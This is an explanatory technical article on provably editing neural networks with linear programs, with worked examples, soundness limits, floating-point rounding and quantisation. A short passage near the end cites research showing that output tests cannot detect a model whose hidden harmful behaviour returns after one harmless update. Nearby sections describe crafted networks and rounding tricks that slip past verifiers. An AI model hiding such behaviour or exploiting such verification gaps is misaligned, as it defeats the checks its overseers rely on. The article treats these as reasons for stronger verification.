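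For example, the line that touches the curve at x = 1 has a slope of about 0.42 and crosses the curve near x = −3.19, where tanh is about −0.997. If the unit's input has upper limit u, the conditions are approximately

high ≥ 0.42u + 0.342 and high ≥ −0.997.

The rule is sound because the line is never below the curve to the right of the crossing point, and the constant is high enough to the left, where the curve is lower than at the crossing point. It is exact only at the two points where the line meets the curve. At u = 0 it gives 0.342 instead of 0, and at u = 3 it gives about 1.6, although tanh never exceeds 1. Capping the limit at 1 would create another "or" condition: either the limit is above the line, or it is at least 1. The lower limit uses the mirror image of this construction.

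The sigmoid function has the same S shape but rises from 0 to 1, and its rule has the same form. Tao and Thakur proved this rule but had not implemented it when they ran their tests, so they excluded two VNN-COMP benchmarks that use sigmoids.

ELU equals x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones, where α is a positive constant. It is a smoother version of ReLU that levels off at −α instead of 0. The upper limit again has to be at least u and at least 0. The smallest such limit is exact when u is at least 0 and too high by at most α when u is negative. For the lower limit, Tao and Thakur draw a line that touches the curve and require the limit to be on or below it.

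This lower rule requires α ≤ 1, which includes the usual setting α = 1, but the paper omits this restriction and allows any positive α. The proof assumes that the ELU curve is convex, so that every tangent stays below it, and the curve is not convex when α > 1. With α = 2, for example, the tangent at x = −0.1 reaches 1.8 at x = 1, where ELU is only 1. The rule would then permit a lower limit above the true value, and the guarantee would fail.

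### From layers to the whole network

The layer rules combine because each layer's output limits are the next layer's input limits. The proof uses induction to show that, for every input in the region, the values entering each edited layer lie within that layer's input limits.

This is true of the first edited layer because its limits are either those of the input box or constants from a sound bounding tool. If it is true of one layer, it is also true of the next. The layer's rule is sound, so values within its incoming limits produce values within its outgoing limits, which are the next layer's incoming limits. The statement therefore holds for every layer, up to the final output. If the program also requires the final limits to lie within the target bounds, every solution gives a network that satisfies the property.

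The proof requires only that each rule be sound, so a poor choice of c or a loose line for tanh cannot invalidate the result. For the same reason, different types of layer can follow each other in any order if each has a sound rule.

The total number of constraints is the sum of those for each layer. A ReLU layer with n units adds 3n, because each unit needs two for its upper limit and one for its lower limit. Suppose a digit classifier has 784 inputs, 100 ReLU units and ten outputs, and editing starts at its first layer. The first affine layer needs 313,800 constraints, the ReLU layer 300 and the output layer 20. Nearly all the constraints therefore come from the first affine layer, the only one whose weights can change.

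### Exact layers do not make an exact network

Tao and Thakur prove that their rules for affine layers, and their upper rule for ReLU, are exact for one layer at a time when the inputs fill the whole box described by the incoming limits. After the first layer, the values that occur usually fill only part of that box. For example, the two units in the network that computes |x| are never active together.

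An example from Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, shows how much this can matter. The network has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = max(x₁ + 6x₂, 0)
h₂ = max(x₁ − 6x₂, 0)
y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂.

The inputs to both ReLU units lie in [−6, 14], so h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 14]. Interval arithmetic then puts y in [−1.8, 1]. For y to reach −1.8, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 14, but h₁ is 14 only when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1, and then h₂ is 2. The sum of h₁ and h₂ never exceeds 16, so the true minimum of y is −0.6. The computed lower bound is 1.2 too low, even though every step used exact limits.

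Loose interval limits can force an unnecessary edit. Suppose y must be at least −1. The network already satisfies this requirement, but its interval limit is −1.8, so the original parameters are infeasible in the linear program. If editing starts at the first layer, the output weights stay fixed, and the smallest edit, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, raises the output bias from 1 to 1.8. This increases every output by 0.8. If editing starts at the output layer, changing one of the two output weights from −0.1 to about −0.043 is enough.

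The looseness of the bounds depends on the weights, so the program can meet its targets partly by choosing weights that give tighter bounds. There are theorems about how far any choice of weights can reduce this looseness.

### Why verifiers' relaxations do not carry over

Many verifiers reduce the problem by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of single numbers. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) gives the usual form for a ReLU unit whose input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u:

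αz ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over the interval. The lower line looks like PREPARED's rule low = c · l, with α in place of c, but it bounds the output at every z in the interval, whereas PREPARED's rule applies only to the lower limit.

Because the lines are functions of z, a verifier can rewrite them in terms of the network's inputs. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* describes the standard procedure, which works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. When only the network's inputs remain, it minimizes the resulting expression over the input box.

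In the example above, both coefficients are −0.1, so the procedure uses the upper lines. These are 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂ + 6) for h₁ and 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂ + 6) for h₂. When they are substituted into the formula for y, the terms containing x₂ cancel:

y ≥ 0.16 − 0.14x₁.

The minimum of the right-hand side is −0.96, at x₁ = 8. This is below the true minimum of −0.6 but much closer to it than −1.8, and it proves that y is at least −1. The bound is tighter because of the cancellation. Interval limits had allowed x₂ to be 1 for one unit and −1 for the other at the same time.

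Editing cannot use the upper line in the same way. Its slope, u/(u − l), depends on the limits of the unit's input, which depend on the unknown weights. Any constants used for l and u would have to be valid for every edit that the program might produce. Tao and Thakur point out that such constants would be extremely loose, and the line would be too. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, the upper line has a height of 1 if the limits are −2 and 2, but 500 if they are −1,000 and 1,000.

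Tao and Thakur describe their upper bound for ReLU as tighter than the verifiers' line. This is true in the sense that their bound is exact for any upper limit of the input, without constants chosen in advance. But the verifiers' line also gives exactly u at z = u, so it is no worse as an upper limit for the whole interval. For smaller z, the line gives an upper bound below u, while PREPARED has only one number for the whole interval. The line is therefore more informative when the weights are known. PREPARED gives up that information so that the weights can vary.

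A method can keep more of the dependence if it allows fewer parameters to change. ProF, a method by Ma and colleagues, repairs classifiers that give different decisions to people who differ only in attributes such as gender or age. It first adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent, which narrows the intervals but provides no guarantee. It then holds those layers fixed and solves for changes to the last layer. Because the earlier weights are known by then, ProF can describe the values entering the last layer with linear functions of the input instead of separate intervals. Ma and colleagues chose this because interval limits alone would have led to larger changes than necessary. The drawback is that ProF must solve a mixed-integer program instead of a linear one.

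## The full linear program, with one edit worked by hand

A network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough for us to write out the whole linear program and solve it by hand. The network computes

y = max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0) + b,

with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and all three biases equal to 0. The input x can be anything in [1, 2], and the output must lie in [0, 1.5].

Both units are on throughout this region, so y = 2x − x = x and the true range is [1, 2]. Every input above 1.5 violates the upper target bound. Interval bound propagation puts the first unit in [2, 4] and the second in [1, 2], which gives an output between 2 − 2 = 0 and 4 − 1 = 3. This interval is three times as wide as the true range because it combines values the units take at different inputs, such as the first unit's value at x = 2 and the second unit's value at x = 1.

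### Writing the program

Suppose editing starts at the first layer. The unknown parameters are then w₁, w₂ and the three biases, while the output weights stay at 1 and −1. For each unit i, the program also needs upper and lower limits for three quantities: pᵢ and qᵢ for the product wᵢx, hᵢ and lᵢ for the input to the ReLU, and Hᵢ and Lᵢ for its output. The rules derived in the previous section give these constraints:

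| Step | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Product wᵢx, with x in [1, 2] | pᵢ ≥ wᵢ and pᵢ ≥ 2wᵢ | qᵢ ≤ wᵢ and qᵢ ≤ 2wᵢ |
| Input to the ReLU | hᵢ = pᵢ + bᵢ | lᵢ = qᵢ + bᵢ |
| Output of the ReLU | Hᵢ ≥ hᵢ and Hᵢ ≥ 0 | Lᵢ = c · lᵢ |
| Output of the network | high = H₁ − L₂ + b | low = L₁ − H₂ + b |
| Target bounds | high ≤ 1.5 | low ≥ 0 |

The second unit's output has a negative weight, so its lower limit appears in the upper limit of y, and its upper limit in the lower limit of y. The linear program has 22 constraints on 19 unknowns (five parameters and 14 limits).

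The quantity to minimise is the sum of the absolute changes,

|w₁ − 2| + |w₂ − 1| + |b₁| + |b₂| + |b|.

An absolute value is not linear, but the larger of two linear expressions can replace it, since |w₁ − 2| is the larger of w₁ − 2 and 2 − w₁. We therefore add an unknown t₁ with the constraints

t₁ ≥ w₁ − 2 and t₁ ≥ 2 − w₁,

and do the same for the other four parameters. The program then minimises the sum of the five t's. Each t must be at least as large as the change it stands for, and at the minimum it is exactly that large, because any excess would add to the sum. This brings the program to 24 unknowns and 32 constraints.

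### The solution with c = 1

Because both units are on for every input in the region, c = 1 is the natural choice. With positive weights and the smallest limits that the constraints allow, the two target conditions become

2w₁ − w₂ + b₁ − b₂ + b ≤ 1.5
w₁ − 2w₂ + b₁ − b₂ + b ≥ 0.

Subtracting the second from the first removes all the biases and leaves

w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1.5.

The left side is the width of the computed output interval, and the right side is the width of the target. Biases can shift the interval but cannot narrow it. The two weights now add up to 3, so they must fall by at least 1.5 in total, and no edit that satisfies the program can cost less than that. (The inequality also holds for negative weights, because pᵢ is always at least 2wᵢ and qᵢ is never more than wᵢ.)

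An edit with a total change of exactly 1.5 must leave the biases at 0 and make the weights add up to 1.5. The two conditions then reduce to 2w₁ − w₂ ≤ 1.5 and w₁ ≥ 2w₂. Among weights with that sum, only w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 satisfies both. The first weight falls by 1 and the second by 0.5. The computed upper limit is now 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the lower limit is 1 − 1 = 0, which match the target bounds. The edited network computes 0.5x on the region, so its true range is the narrower [0.5, 1].

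### The solution with c = 0

With c = 0, both lower limits Lᵢ are 0, so high = H₁ + b and low = b − H₂. The output interval has width H₁ + H₂, which is at least 2w₁ + 2w₂ + b₁ + b₂. If the biases stay at 0, w₁ + w₂ can be at most 0.75, which requires a total change of at least 2.25. Lowering b₁ or b₂ instead would not reduce the total change, because lowering a bias by 1 narrows the interval by 1, while lowering a weight by 1 narrows it by 2.

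For this choice of c, the smallest edit keeps the biases at 0. The lower target bound then requires H₂ = 0, so w₂ = 0, and the upper one requires 2w₁ ≤ 1.5, so w₁ = 0.75. The weights change by 1.25 and 1, for a total of 2.25. The two units can also take different values of c. Setting c = 1 for the first and c = 0 for the second gives a total of 1.875, and the reverse gives 2.25.

### The smallest edit that works

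Without the relaxation, reducing w₁ from 2 to 1.75 would be enough. The output on the region would become 0.75x, which lies in [0.75, 1.5], and the total change would be 0.25. No smaller edit of the same parameters works, because the output at x = 2 has to fall from 2 to 1.5, and a unit of change in any of these parameters moves that output by at most 2.

| Method | w₁ | w₂ | Total change | True range on [1, 2] |
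|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2 | 1 | 0 | [1, 2] |
| Linear program, c = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | [0.5, 1] |
| Linear program, c = 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.25 | [0.75, 1.5] |
| Exact problem | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 | [0.75, 1.5] |

The exact edit satisfies neither program. With w₁ = 1.75, the units lie in [1.75, 3.5] and [1, 2], so the computed output interval is [−0.25, 2.5], which is much wider than the target.

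The last two edits in the table produce the same function, 0.75x for positive x and 0 for negative x, although one changes the weights nine times as much as the other. The edit with w₂ = 0 switches the second unit off, so interval arithmetic has only one unit to track and cannot lose any dependence between units. The program with c = 0 therefore reached the right function, but with a larger weight change than that function required. The program with c = 1 changed the weights less but the outputs more, lowering the output at x = 2 from 2 to 1 when 1.5 would have been low enough.

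Tao and Thakur say that a solution of their linear program solves the interval editing problem, but their proof covers only the output bounds, not the size of the change. In this example, the change the program finds is six times the minimum, even with the better choice of c.

### Other measures of change

A linear program can also minimise the largest change to any single parameter. One unknown t then replaces the five, and every parameter's change must lie between −t and t. Sotoudeh and Thakur offer both measures for PRDNN. A Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, would make the problem a quadratic program, which is still solvable in polynomial time but needs a different type of solver.

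The choice of measure can change the edit considerably. In the example with c = 1, the two weights must still fall by 1.5 in total, so the largest change is at least 0.75. Lowering both weights by 0.75 gives w₁ = 1.25 and w₂ = 0.25, and lowering the output bias b by 0.75 then brings the computed interval to [0, 1.5]. On the region, the edited network computes x − 0.75, which keeps the original slope and shifts the output down, whereas minimising the sum halved the slope and left the biases unchanged. The absolute changes in this edit sum to 2.25.

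Tao and colleagues combined the two measures in APRNN and applied them to the outputs at the corners of the region as well as to the parameters. Including the outputs addresses more directly what a user probably cares about. APRNN can do this easily because it fixes the activation pattern, which makes the output at each corner a linear function of the unknowns. PREPARED does not fix the pattern, and its objective contains only the parameters.

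### The general procedure

For a larger network, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the first layer to edit, and freeze every layer before it.
2. Use a sound bounding tool, such as DeepPoly or auto_LiRPA, to compute constant limits on the values that enter this layer when the network's input ranges over the region.
3. Write the constraints for the first edited layer, with its weights and biases as unknowns, and then for each later layer, with only the biases as unknowns. Choose a constant c for each ReLU unit.
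4. Add the condition on the final output limits. Limits on how far each parameter may move can go in here too, as two more inequalities per parameter.
5. Add the unknowns that measure the change, and minimise their sum with a linear-programming solver. (Tao and Thakur used the commercial solver Gurobi.)
6. If the solver finds a solution, copy the new weights and biases into the network. If there is none, try another starting layer or other values of c.

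On the networks from the verification competition, Tao and Thakur tried starting the edit at layers ranging from the last to the eighth from the end. The starting layer matters even in the two-unit network. If editing starts at its output layer, the two ReLU units keep their ranges of [2, 4] and [1, 2], and the unknowns are the output weights, now 1 and −1, and the output bias. The best solution halves both weights, to 0.5 and −0.5. The computed interval is then [0, 1.5], and the total change is 1 instead of 1.5. This edit produces the same function as the first-layer edit with c = 1. An exact method confined to the output layer could meet the bounds with an even smaller change, since lowering the first output weight by 0.125, to 0.875, gives 0.75x again.

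### Freezing the early layers

Frozen layers add nothing to the linear program, so one can edit even very large models. Tao and Thakur used their later method, which constrains gradients at individual inputs, to edit two language models with about 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Editing the smaller one for 100 sentences took nine minutes, and the larger one for 200 sentences took 32 minutes. Editing for individual inputs is simpler in one respect than editing over a region, because each input produces known values at the first edited layer. For a region, a bounding tool must enclose the range of possible values at that layer, and the quality of the edit depends on how tightly it does so.

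Suppose the original two-unit network has one more layer, which multiplies y by a weight v = 1 and adds a bias of 0. Everything before this layer is frozen, and the target is still [0, 1.5]. If the tool reports the interval limits for y, [0, 3], then v has to fall to 0.5. If it reports the true range, [1, 2], then v only has to fall to 0.75, so the better bounds halve the change.

Because the frozen weights are constants, the tool can use a verifier's linear relaxation, in which 2x − x simplifies to x. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced such a relaxation. On average, it removed 59.64% more of the overestimation than an earlier method that switched to constant limits at uncertain units. The paper also proves that an error at one unit can grow exponentially before it reaches the output, so tight bounds in the early layers are especially valuable.

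Frozen layers may contain activation functions for which nobody has worked out good bounding lines by hand. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only an upper bound on the function's steepness or a list of its critical points. It chooses a slope for each line and shifts the line until it lies wholly above or below the function. With these lines, they verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best existing methods. Tao and Thakur's procedure accepts limits from any sound tool, so a user could apply this method to the frozen layers without changing the linear program.

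### Polytopes as input and output regions

Enclosing an input polytope in a box at the first edited layer loses some information. For example, the smallest box around the triangle 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 is the unit square, which has twice the area. If editing starts at the first layer, the program uses the square, where x₁ − x₂ can be as low as −1, although it is never negative in the triangle. If the first layer is frozen instead and one of its units computes x₁ − x₂, a tool that works with the triangle's inequalities can find the unit's correct range, [0, 1], and the rest of the program benefits from that tighter range.

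An output polytope is a list of inequalities, each of which limits a weighted sum of the outputs. In each inequality, Tao and Thakur replace each output with its upper limit if the coefficient is positive and its lower limit if the coefficient is negative. This gives the worst case within the output box, so if the inequality holds there, it holds for every output the network can produce. Because the coefficients are known, the condition is linear in the unknown limits.

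For a classifier that must give label k, the condition on every other label j becomes

high_j ≤ low_k − m,

where m is a small positive margin. The margin is necessary because a linear program cannot express the strict inequality yⱼ < yₖ. Under this condition, the interval for the correct label must lie entirely above all the others.

The condition can be much stricter than the property. Suppose a hidden unit h lies in [0, 1] and the two outputs are y₁ = h and y₂ = h + 0.5. The second is always larger, but their intervals, [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5], overlap. One remedy is to bound the difference directly. If the last layer computes y₁ = w₁h + b₁ and y₂ = w₂h + b₂, then

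y₂ − y₁ = (w₂ − w₁)h + (b₂ − b₁).

The difference of two unknown weights is still linear, so the rule for a product applies to w₂ − w₁ as it does to a single weight. In this example w₂ − w₁ = 0, and the difference is exactly 0.5. Tao and Thakur's formula uses the separate limits instead.

Separate limits on each output are most restrictive when the constraint is an equality. To satisfy y₁ − y₂ = 0, the formula requires high₁ ≤ low₂ and high₂ ≤ low₁. Both can hold only if the two intervals have zero width, so each output must be constant over the whole region. The conservation law in the mantle-flow experiment is an equality among four velocities, so the formula as printed would force each velocity to be constant over the region. The edited network nevertheless remained accurate, which suggests that the implementation handled these equations differently, but the paper does not explain how.

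### Several properties at once

The linear program can impose several properties at once. Each property has its own set of limits and constraints, but all of them use the same unknown weights and biases. Each property also has its own box at the first edited layer and its own output condition. The values of c can differ between properties, since a unit may be on throughout one region and off throughout another.

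The two-unit network shows why it can be worth including a property that already holds. Suppose the output must also be at least 2 whenever x lies in [3, 4]. The original network satisfies this, because its output there is x. The edit to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5 breaks it, since the output at x = 3 falls to 1.5. With c = 1 and the biases at 0, the new property adds the constraint

3w₁ − 4w₂ ≥ 2.

The best solution of the combined program is w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.1, with a total change of 2.1. The network then computes 0.7x, which lies in [0.7, 1.4] on the first region and in [2.1, 2.8] on the second. (The exact edit, w₁ = 1.75, satisfies both properties at its original cost of 0.25.)

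The program grows in proportion to the number of properties. If the last layer has 100 inputs and ten outputs, each image adds 4,020 constraints for the layer and nine for the label. Fifty images need about 201,000 constraints, all on the same 1,010 parameters. The program is still linear, so the polynomial-time guarantee still applies.

### Either-or properties

For rules joined by "or", such as the ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, Tao and Thakur use mixed-integer programming. A standard encoding gives each alternative an unknown z that is either 0 or 1. Setting z = 1 enforces that alternative's constraints, while z = 0 loosens them by a constant large enough that they have no effect. A final constraint requires at least one z to be 1.

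This formulation is also stricter than the property because it requires a single alternative to hold over the whole output box, while the property lets different inputs satisfy different alternatives. For the aircraft rule, the same advisory must score lower than "clear of conflict" for every input in the region, even if two advisories together would cover every input.

An artificial requirement on the two-unit network shows that the formulation can force an unnecessary edit. Suppose that for every x in [1, 2] the output must be either at most 1.5 or at least 1.5. Every number satisfies this, so the network needs no edit. But the formulation requires the whole computed interval to lie on one side of 1.5, and that interval is [0, 3]. With c = 1, the smallest change that brings the interval to 1.5 or below is lowering w₁ by 0.75, and the smallest that brings it to 1.5 or above is lowering w₂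 by 0.75. The program therefore changes a weight by 0.75 even though the original network already met the requirement. Dividing the input region into pieces would allow a different alternative on each piece.

The polynomial-time theorem does not cover mixed-integer programs. A single either-or property is still manageable, because one can solve a separate linear program for each alternative and keep the result with the lowest objective value. The aircraft rule would take four linear programs, one for each of the other advisories. With several such properties, the numbers of alternatives multiply, so ten rules with four alternatives each would take 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, linear programs. A mixed-integer solver can often eliminate many combinations at once, but in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with the number of rules.

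## What the guarantee covers

A solution of the linear program proves one statement about the new parameters θ′:

for every x with l ≤ x ≤ u, L ≤ N(x; θ′) ≤ U.

The guarantee covers every input in the box, however small the gaps between tested points. No finite set of tests can establish this. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, study edits that remove one skill from a small network and preserve another. They built an edit that seems to have removed the skill at all 40,401 points of a test grid, but the skill survives in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart. Such gaps also arise by accident. The researchers trained 160 networks with four or five inputs in the ordinary way, and a solver found three whose edits had not removed the skill everywhere. Those edits had passed a full grid and 1,000 random tests.

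The guarantee holds for any valid edit, even if the solver stops early and returns one larger than necessary.

The guarantee keeps outputs within the set bounds but does not ensure that they are accurate. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the input 1.2 gave the output 1.2 before the edit and gives 0.6 after the edit with c = 1. Both outputs lie in [0, 1.5], so the edit changed an output that was already acceptable, but the proof still holds.

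### Inputs outside the region

The guarantee covers only inputs inside the input region, but the edit also changes outputs outside it. For example, the edit to the two-unit network halves the output for every positive input, although the region is only [1, 2].

Tao and Thakur edited a CIFAR10 classifier so that it provably gives the right label throughout fifty small boxes, each centred on a foggy image. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 79.24% to 75.25%. The guarantee covers only those boxes, so a user who wants to protect outputs in other regions has to add those regions as further properties.

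### Solver tolerance

The proof assumes that every constraint holds exactly. But solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of binary digits, so they have to accept small violations. Tao and Thakur used Gurobi, which accepts violations of up to 10⁻⁶ by default, according to its *FeasibilityTol* page. Users can set this tolerance between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻².

The earlier unit computes 2a − 3b + t, where a and b lie in [0, 1], and its output must not exceed 2.5. The exact solution is t = 0.5, but a solver with the default tolerance may also accept t = 0.500001. The output at a = 1, b = 0 is then 2.500001, which violates the bound.

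Small violations can add up. A unit connected to 784 pixels has 784 product limits, each of which may be 10⁻⁶ too low, and the equation that adds them up may be off by another 10⁻⁶. In the worst case, the unit's upper limit is 0.000785 too low, and the weights of later layers can magnify the error.

A solver may report a solution to a program that has no exact one. For problems on the boundary between feasible and infeasible, Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* guide recommends tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ and solving again, which in many cases shows that no solution exists.

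The margin m in the condition for classifiers, high_j ≤ low_k − m, has to be larger than the solver's tolerance. If m is 10⁻⁷ and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, the solver may accept a solution in which high_j exceeds low_k by 9 × 10⁻⁷.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even an exact solution changes slightly when someone copies it into a network. PyTorch, the library in which Tao and Thakur implemented PREPARED, stores weights as 32-bit numbers by default, and the closest such number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. The computer also rounds the result of almost every multiplication and addition, so the order of the operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1.

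In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard exploited floating-point error to find inputs that a network misclassified even though a verifier had proved it robust on those inputs. They recommended that verifiers model the floating-point details of both their own computation and the deployed network's.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether loose bounds absorb such tiny rounding errors, using a certifier that deliberately uses a cautious estimate of how fast a network's outputs can change. The certifier computes with exact fractions and has been proved correct, but it assumes that the network also computes exactly. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶,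 which are far too small to matter in practice. A search of the test images found none at the usual radii.

The result was different when Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and 9,549 of 10,000 test images still passed certification. For 24 of those, Murray found a second image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The count was 204 for a classifier of clothing images and 370 for a CIFAR10 classifier.

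An edited network lies between these cases. Nothing in the optimisation favours huge weights that cancel each other, and Tao and Thakur's cap of 10 on each parameter's change rules out the most extreme ones. But minimising the change usually leaves the computed limits at the target bounds, because moving them further inside would require a larger change. Any remaining slack comes from the looseness of the relaxation. There was plenty of slack in the two-unit network, whose true range after the edit was [0.5, 1] inside a target of [0, 1.5], but none in the example with t.

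In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a function on real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns the program that runs. The same network can give different outputs depending on its precision, hardware, software library and the number of inputs it processes at once. They built networks whose behaviour depended on such details and tested eight well-known verifiers on them, including MN-BaB, which Tao and Thakur used to check their edited image classifiers. Every verifier missed the harmful behaviour in at least some of the networks.

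Rounding can also break a proof's assumptions about activation functions. ReLU needs no rounding, but tanh and sigmoid do, and PREPARED's proofs for them assume that the function never decreases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, a substitute for sigmoid that needs less computation, loses this property in 32-bit arithmetic. The study tests general software-verification tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single activation functions to whole networks. Such tools analyse the program as written, which avoids a mismatch between the proof and the program, but Murray reports that they still work only on small networks.

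### Safety margins

To guarantee outputs in [L, U] despite numerical errors, the user can solve the program with the narrower bounds [L + m, U − m], where m is larger than all the errors combined.

Uddin and colleagues show how to choose such a margin. They convert each stored weight to an exact fraction before the proof, so the proved network has the same weights as the stored one and differs from the running network only by rounding error. For their small networks in 64-bit arithmetic, this error is about 10⁻¹³ by a standard error analysis. They then prove the main claims again with a margin of 10⁻⁹ for a toy network and 10⁻⁶ for a small transformer. They also construct a claim with no margin, which the solver proves but the running program violates by about 10⁻¹⁶ on roughly a quarter of the region.

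These margins might not be enough at lower precision. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic is about 500 million times coarser than in 64-bit arithmetic, which would raise an error estimate of 10⁻¹³ to roughly 5 × 10⁻⁵. Larger networks also accumulate more rounding error because they perform more operations.

Murray calculates the margin separately for each network. The new certifier bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the radius, and it certifies an input only if the winning score's lead also covers this movement. In 32-bit arithmetic, the share of certified test images fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for handwritten digits and from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR10. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raised the CIFAR10 figure to 32.95%. Rounding error grows with the magnitude of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR10 but 35 times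 for a character classifier with the same architecture. The character classifier lost only 1.16 percentage points, so network size does not explain the CIFAR10 drop. The margin did not reduce the share of certified inputs in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no inputs on any of the networks.

Narrowing the bounds to leave a margin for error does not work for an equation, because the interval [0, 0] cannot be narrowed. In the mantle-flow experiment, the velocity through the boundary had to be exactly 0, and Tao and Thakur report a boundary error of 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ on the test set. Solver tolerance, rounding, or test inputs outside the edited region could explain an error of this size. A property that a deployed network can satisfy would require the velocity to stay within a stated tolerance of 0.

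### Checking the rounded network

A margin chosen in advance may turn out too small, so the user should check the network again after rounding its weights. For interval editing, the check is simple:

1. Round the new weights and biases to the format in which the network will run.
2. Compute the limits of each edited layer again by interval bound propagation, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up.
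3. Compare the final limits with the original target bounds. If they fall outside, increase m and solve the program again.

The check passes once through the edited layers. In exact arithmetic it never gives wider limits than the program's own solution, because the weights are now known and each ReLU unit's lower limit no longer needs the constant c. It also removes the need to trust the solver. A second optimiser would be a less independent check. Szász and colleagues report that an earlier attack, designed to trigger numerical errors, caused wrong results only in verifiers that use some form of optimisation.

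Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound for the running program if the program always performs its operations in the same known order and the check uses the same order and precision. If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, this guarantee no longer holds. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible solution.

The constant limits for the frozen layers must also hold under rounding, and allowing for this can greatly reduce the share of inputs that can be verified. Murray measured the effect on DeepPoly, one of the tools that Tao and Thakur used for these limits. In exact arithmetic, 41.26% of CIFAR10 test images were both correctly classified and verified. With an allowance for 32-bit rounding, the share fell to 3.00%, and Murray notes that even this allowance was too small.

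### Changes after the proof

The proof applies only to one set of weights. Further training, pruning (deleting weights) and quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) all change that set. Changing how the software scales its inputs doesn't affect the weights, but it can move real inputs out of the region. The property may still hold after any of these changes, but confirming this requires a new check.

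Quantising the two-unit network illustrates this. The smallest possible edit lowered w₁ to 1.75 and left w₂ at 1, so the largest output was exactly 1.5. If the storage format allows only multiples of 0.2, w₁ rounds to 1.8 and the output at x = 2 rises to 1.6.

A margin in the target interval can allow for rounding. Rounding to multiples of 0.2 moves each weight by at most 0.1, so for inputs up to 2 it moves each unit's output by at most 0.2 and the network's output by at most 0.4. Targeting [0.4, 1.1] therefore guarantees [0, 1.5] after rounding. But with this margin, the smallest edit grows from 0.25 to 0.45, and the linear program's edit with c = 1 grows from 1.5 to 2.3.

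As the number format gets coarser, rounding becomes less like a small numerical error. Rounding the best real-valued weights to a grid does not always give the best weights on that grid, and rounding a valid edit may make it invalid even when the grid contains a valid one. Wurm therefore recommends that developers of a repair tool choose whether it searches over real numbers or a finite set of values, and state their choice.

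According to Wurm, weights can also change because of deliberate bit-flip attacks, memory faults caused by radiation, and natural variation in analogue chips. A guarantee against these changes would have to hold for every set of weights that could result, which is a stronger requirement than that of interval editing.

A model needs a new check after an update, even if it was tested beforehand. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 paper by Bakman and colleagues that Uddin and colleagues cite, proves that tests of a fixed model's outputs cannot distinguish a robust model from one whose hidden harmful behaviour returns after a single harmless update. The simplest policy is to make the provable edit after all other changes to the weights, as Tao and Thakur did with the mantle-flow network, and to repeat the check whenever the weights change again.

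### Regions that miss the important inputs

A proof's usefulness depends on the region it covers. For the aircraft rule about distant, slow intruders, a box is the natural choice, but the guarantee applies only to the numbers the network receives. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may receive an input outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply, even though the aircraft is in the situation the rule describes.

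Boxes of pixel values are harder to justify. The boxes in the CIFAR10 experiment extend only half a brightness step in each direction, so the image at the centre of each box is the only one whose pixel values all fall on whole steps. The proof also covers infinitely many other images, but these have pixel values between steps, as might result from resizing an image in software. For the TinyImageNet classifier, Tao and Thakur let each pixel value move by 1/255, which is one full step.

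Neither box contains pictures that a person would call similar, such as the same scene in thicker fog, because changing the fog alters many pixels by much more than one step. Tao and Thakur tested the edited CIFAR10 classifier on 200 versions of the fifty images with different levels of corruption, and it classified 189 correctly. This is evidence that the edit generalised, but the proof does not cover any of these versions.

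The mismatch is greater for text. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a box around one embedding may not contain any other token's embedding. In a small transformer, Uddin and colleagues found that replacing one token with another moved the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the radius for which they could prove that the edit worked. Their guarantee for that model therefore covers small numerical disturbances but no rewording.

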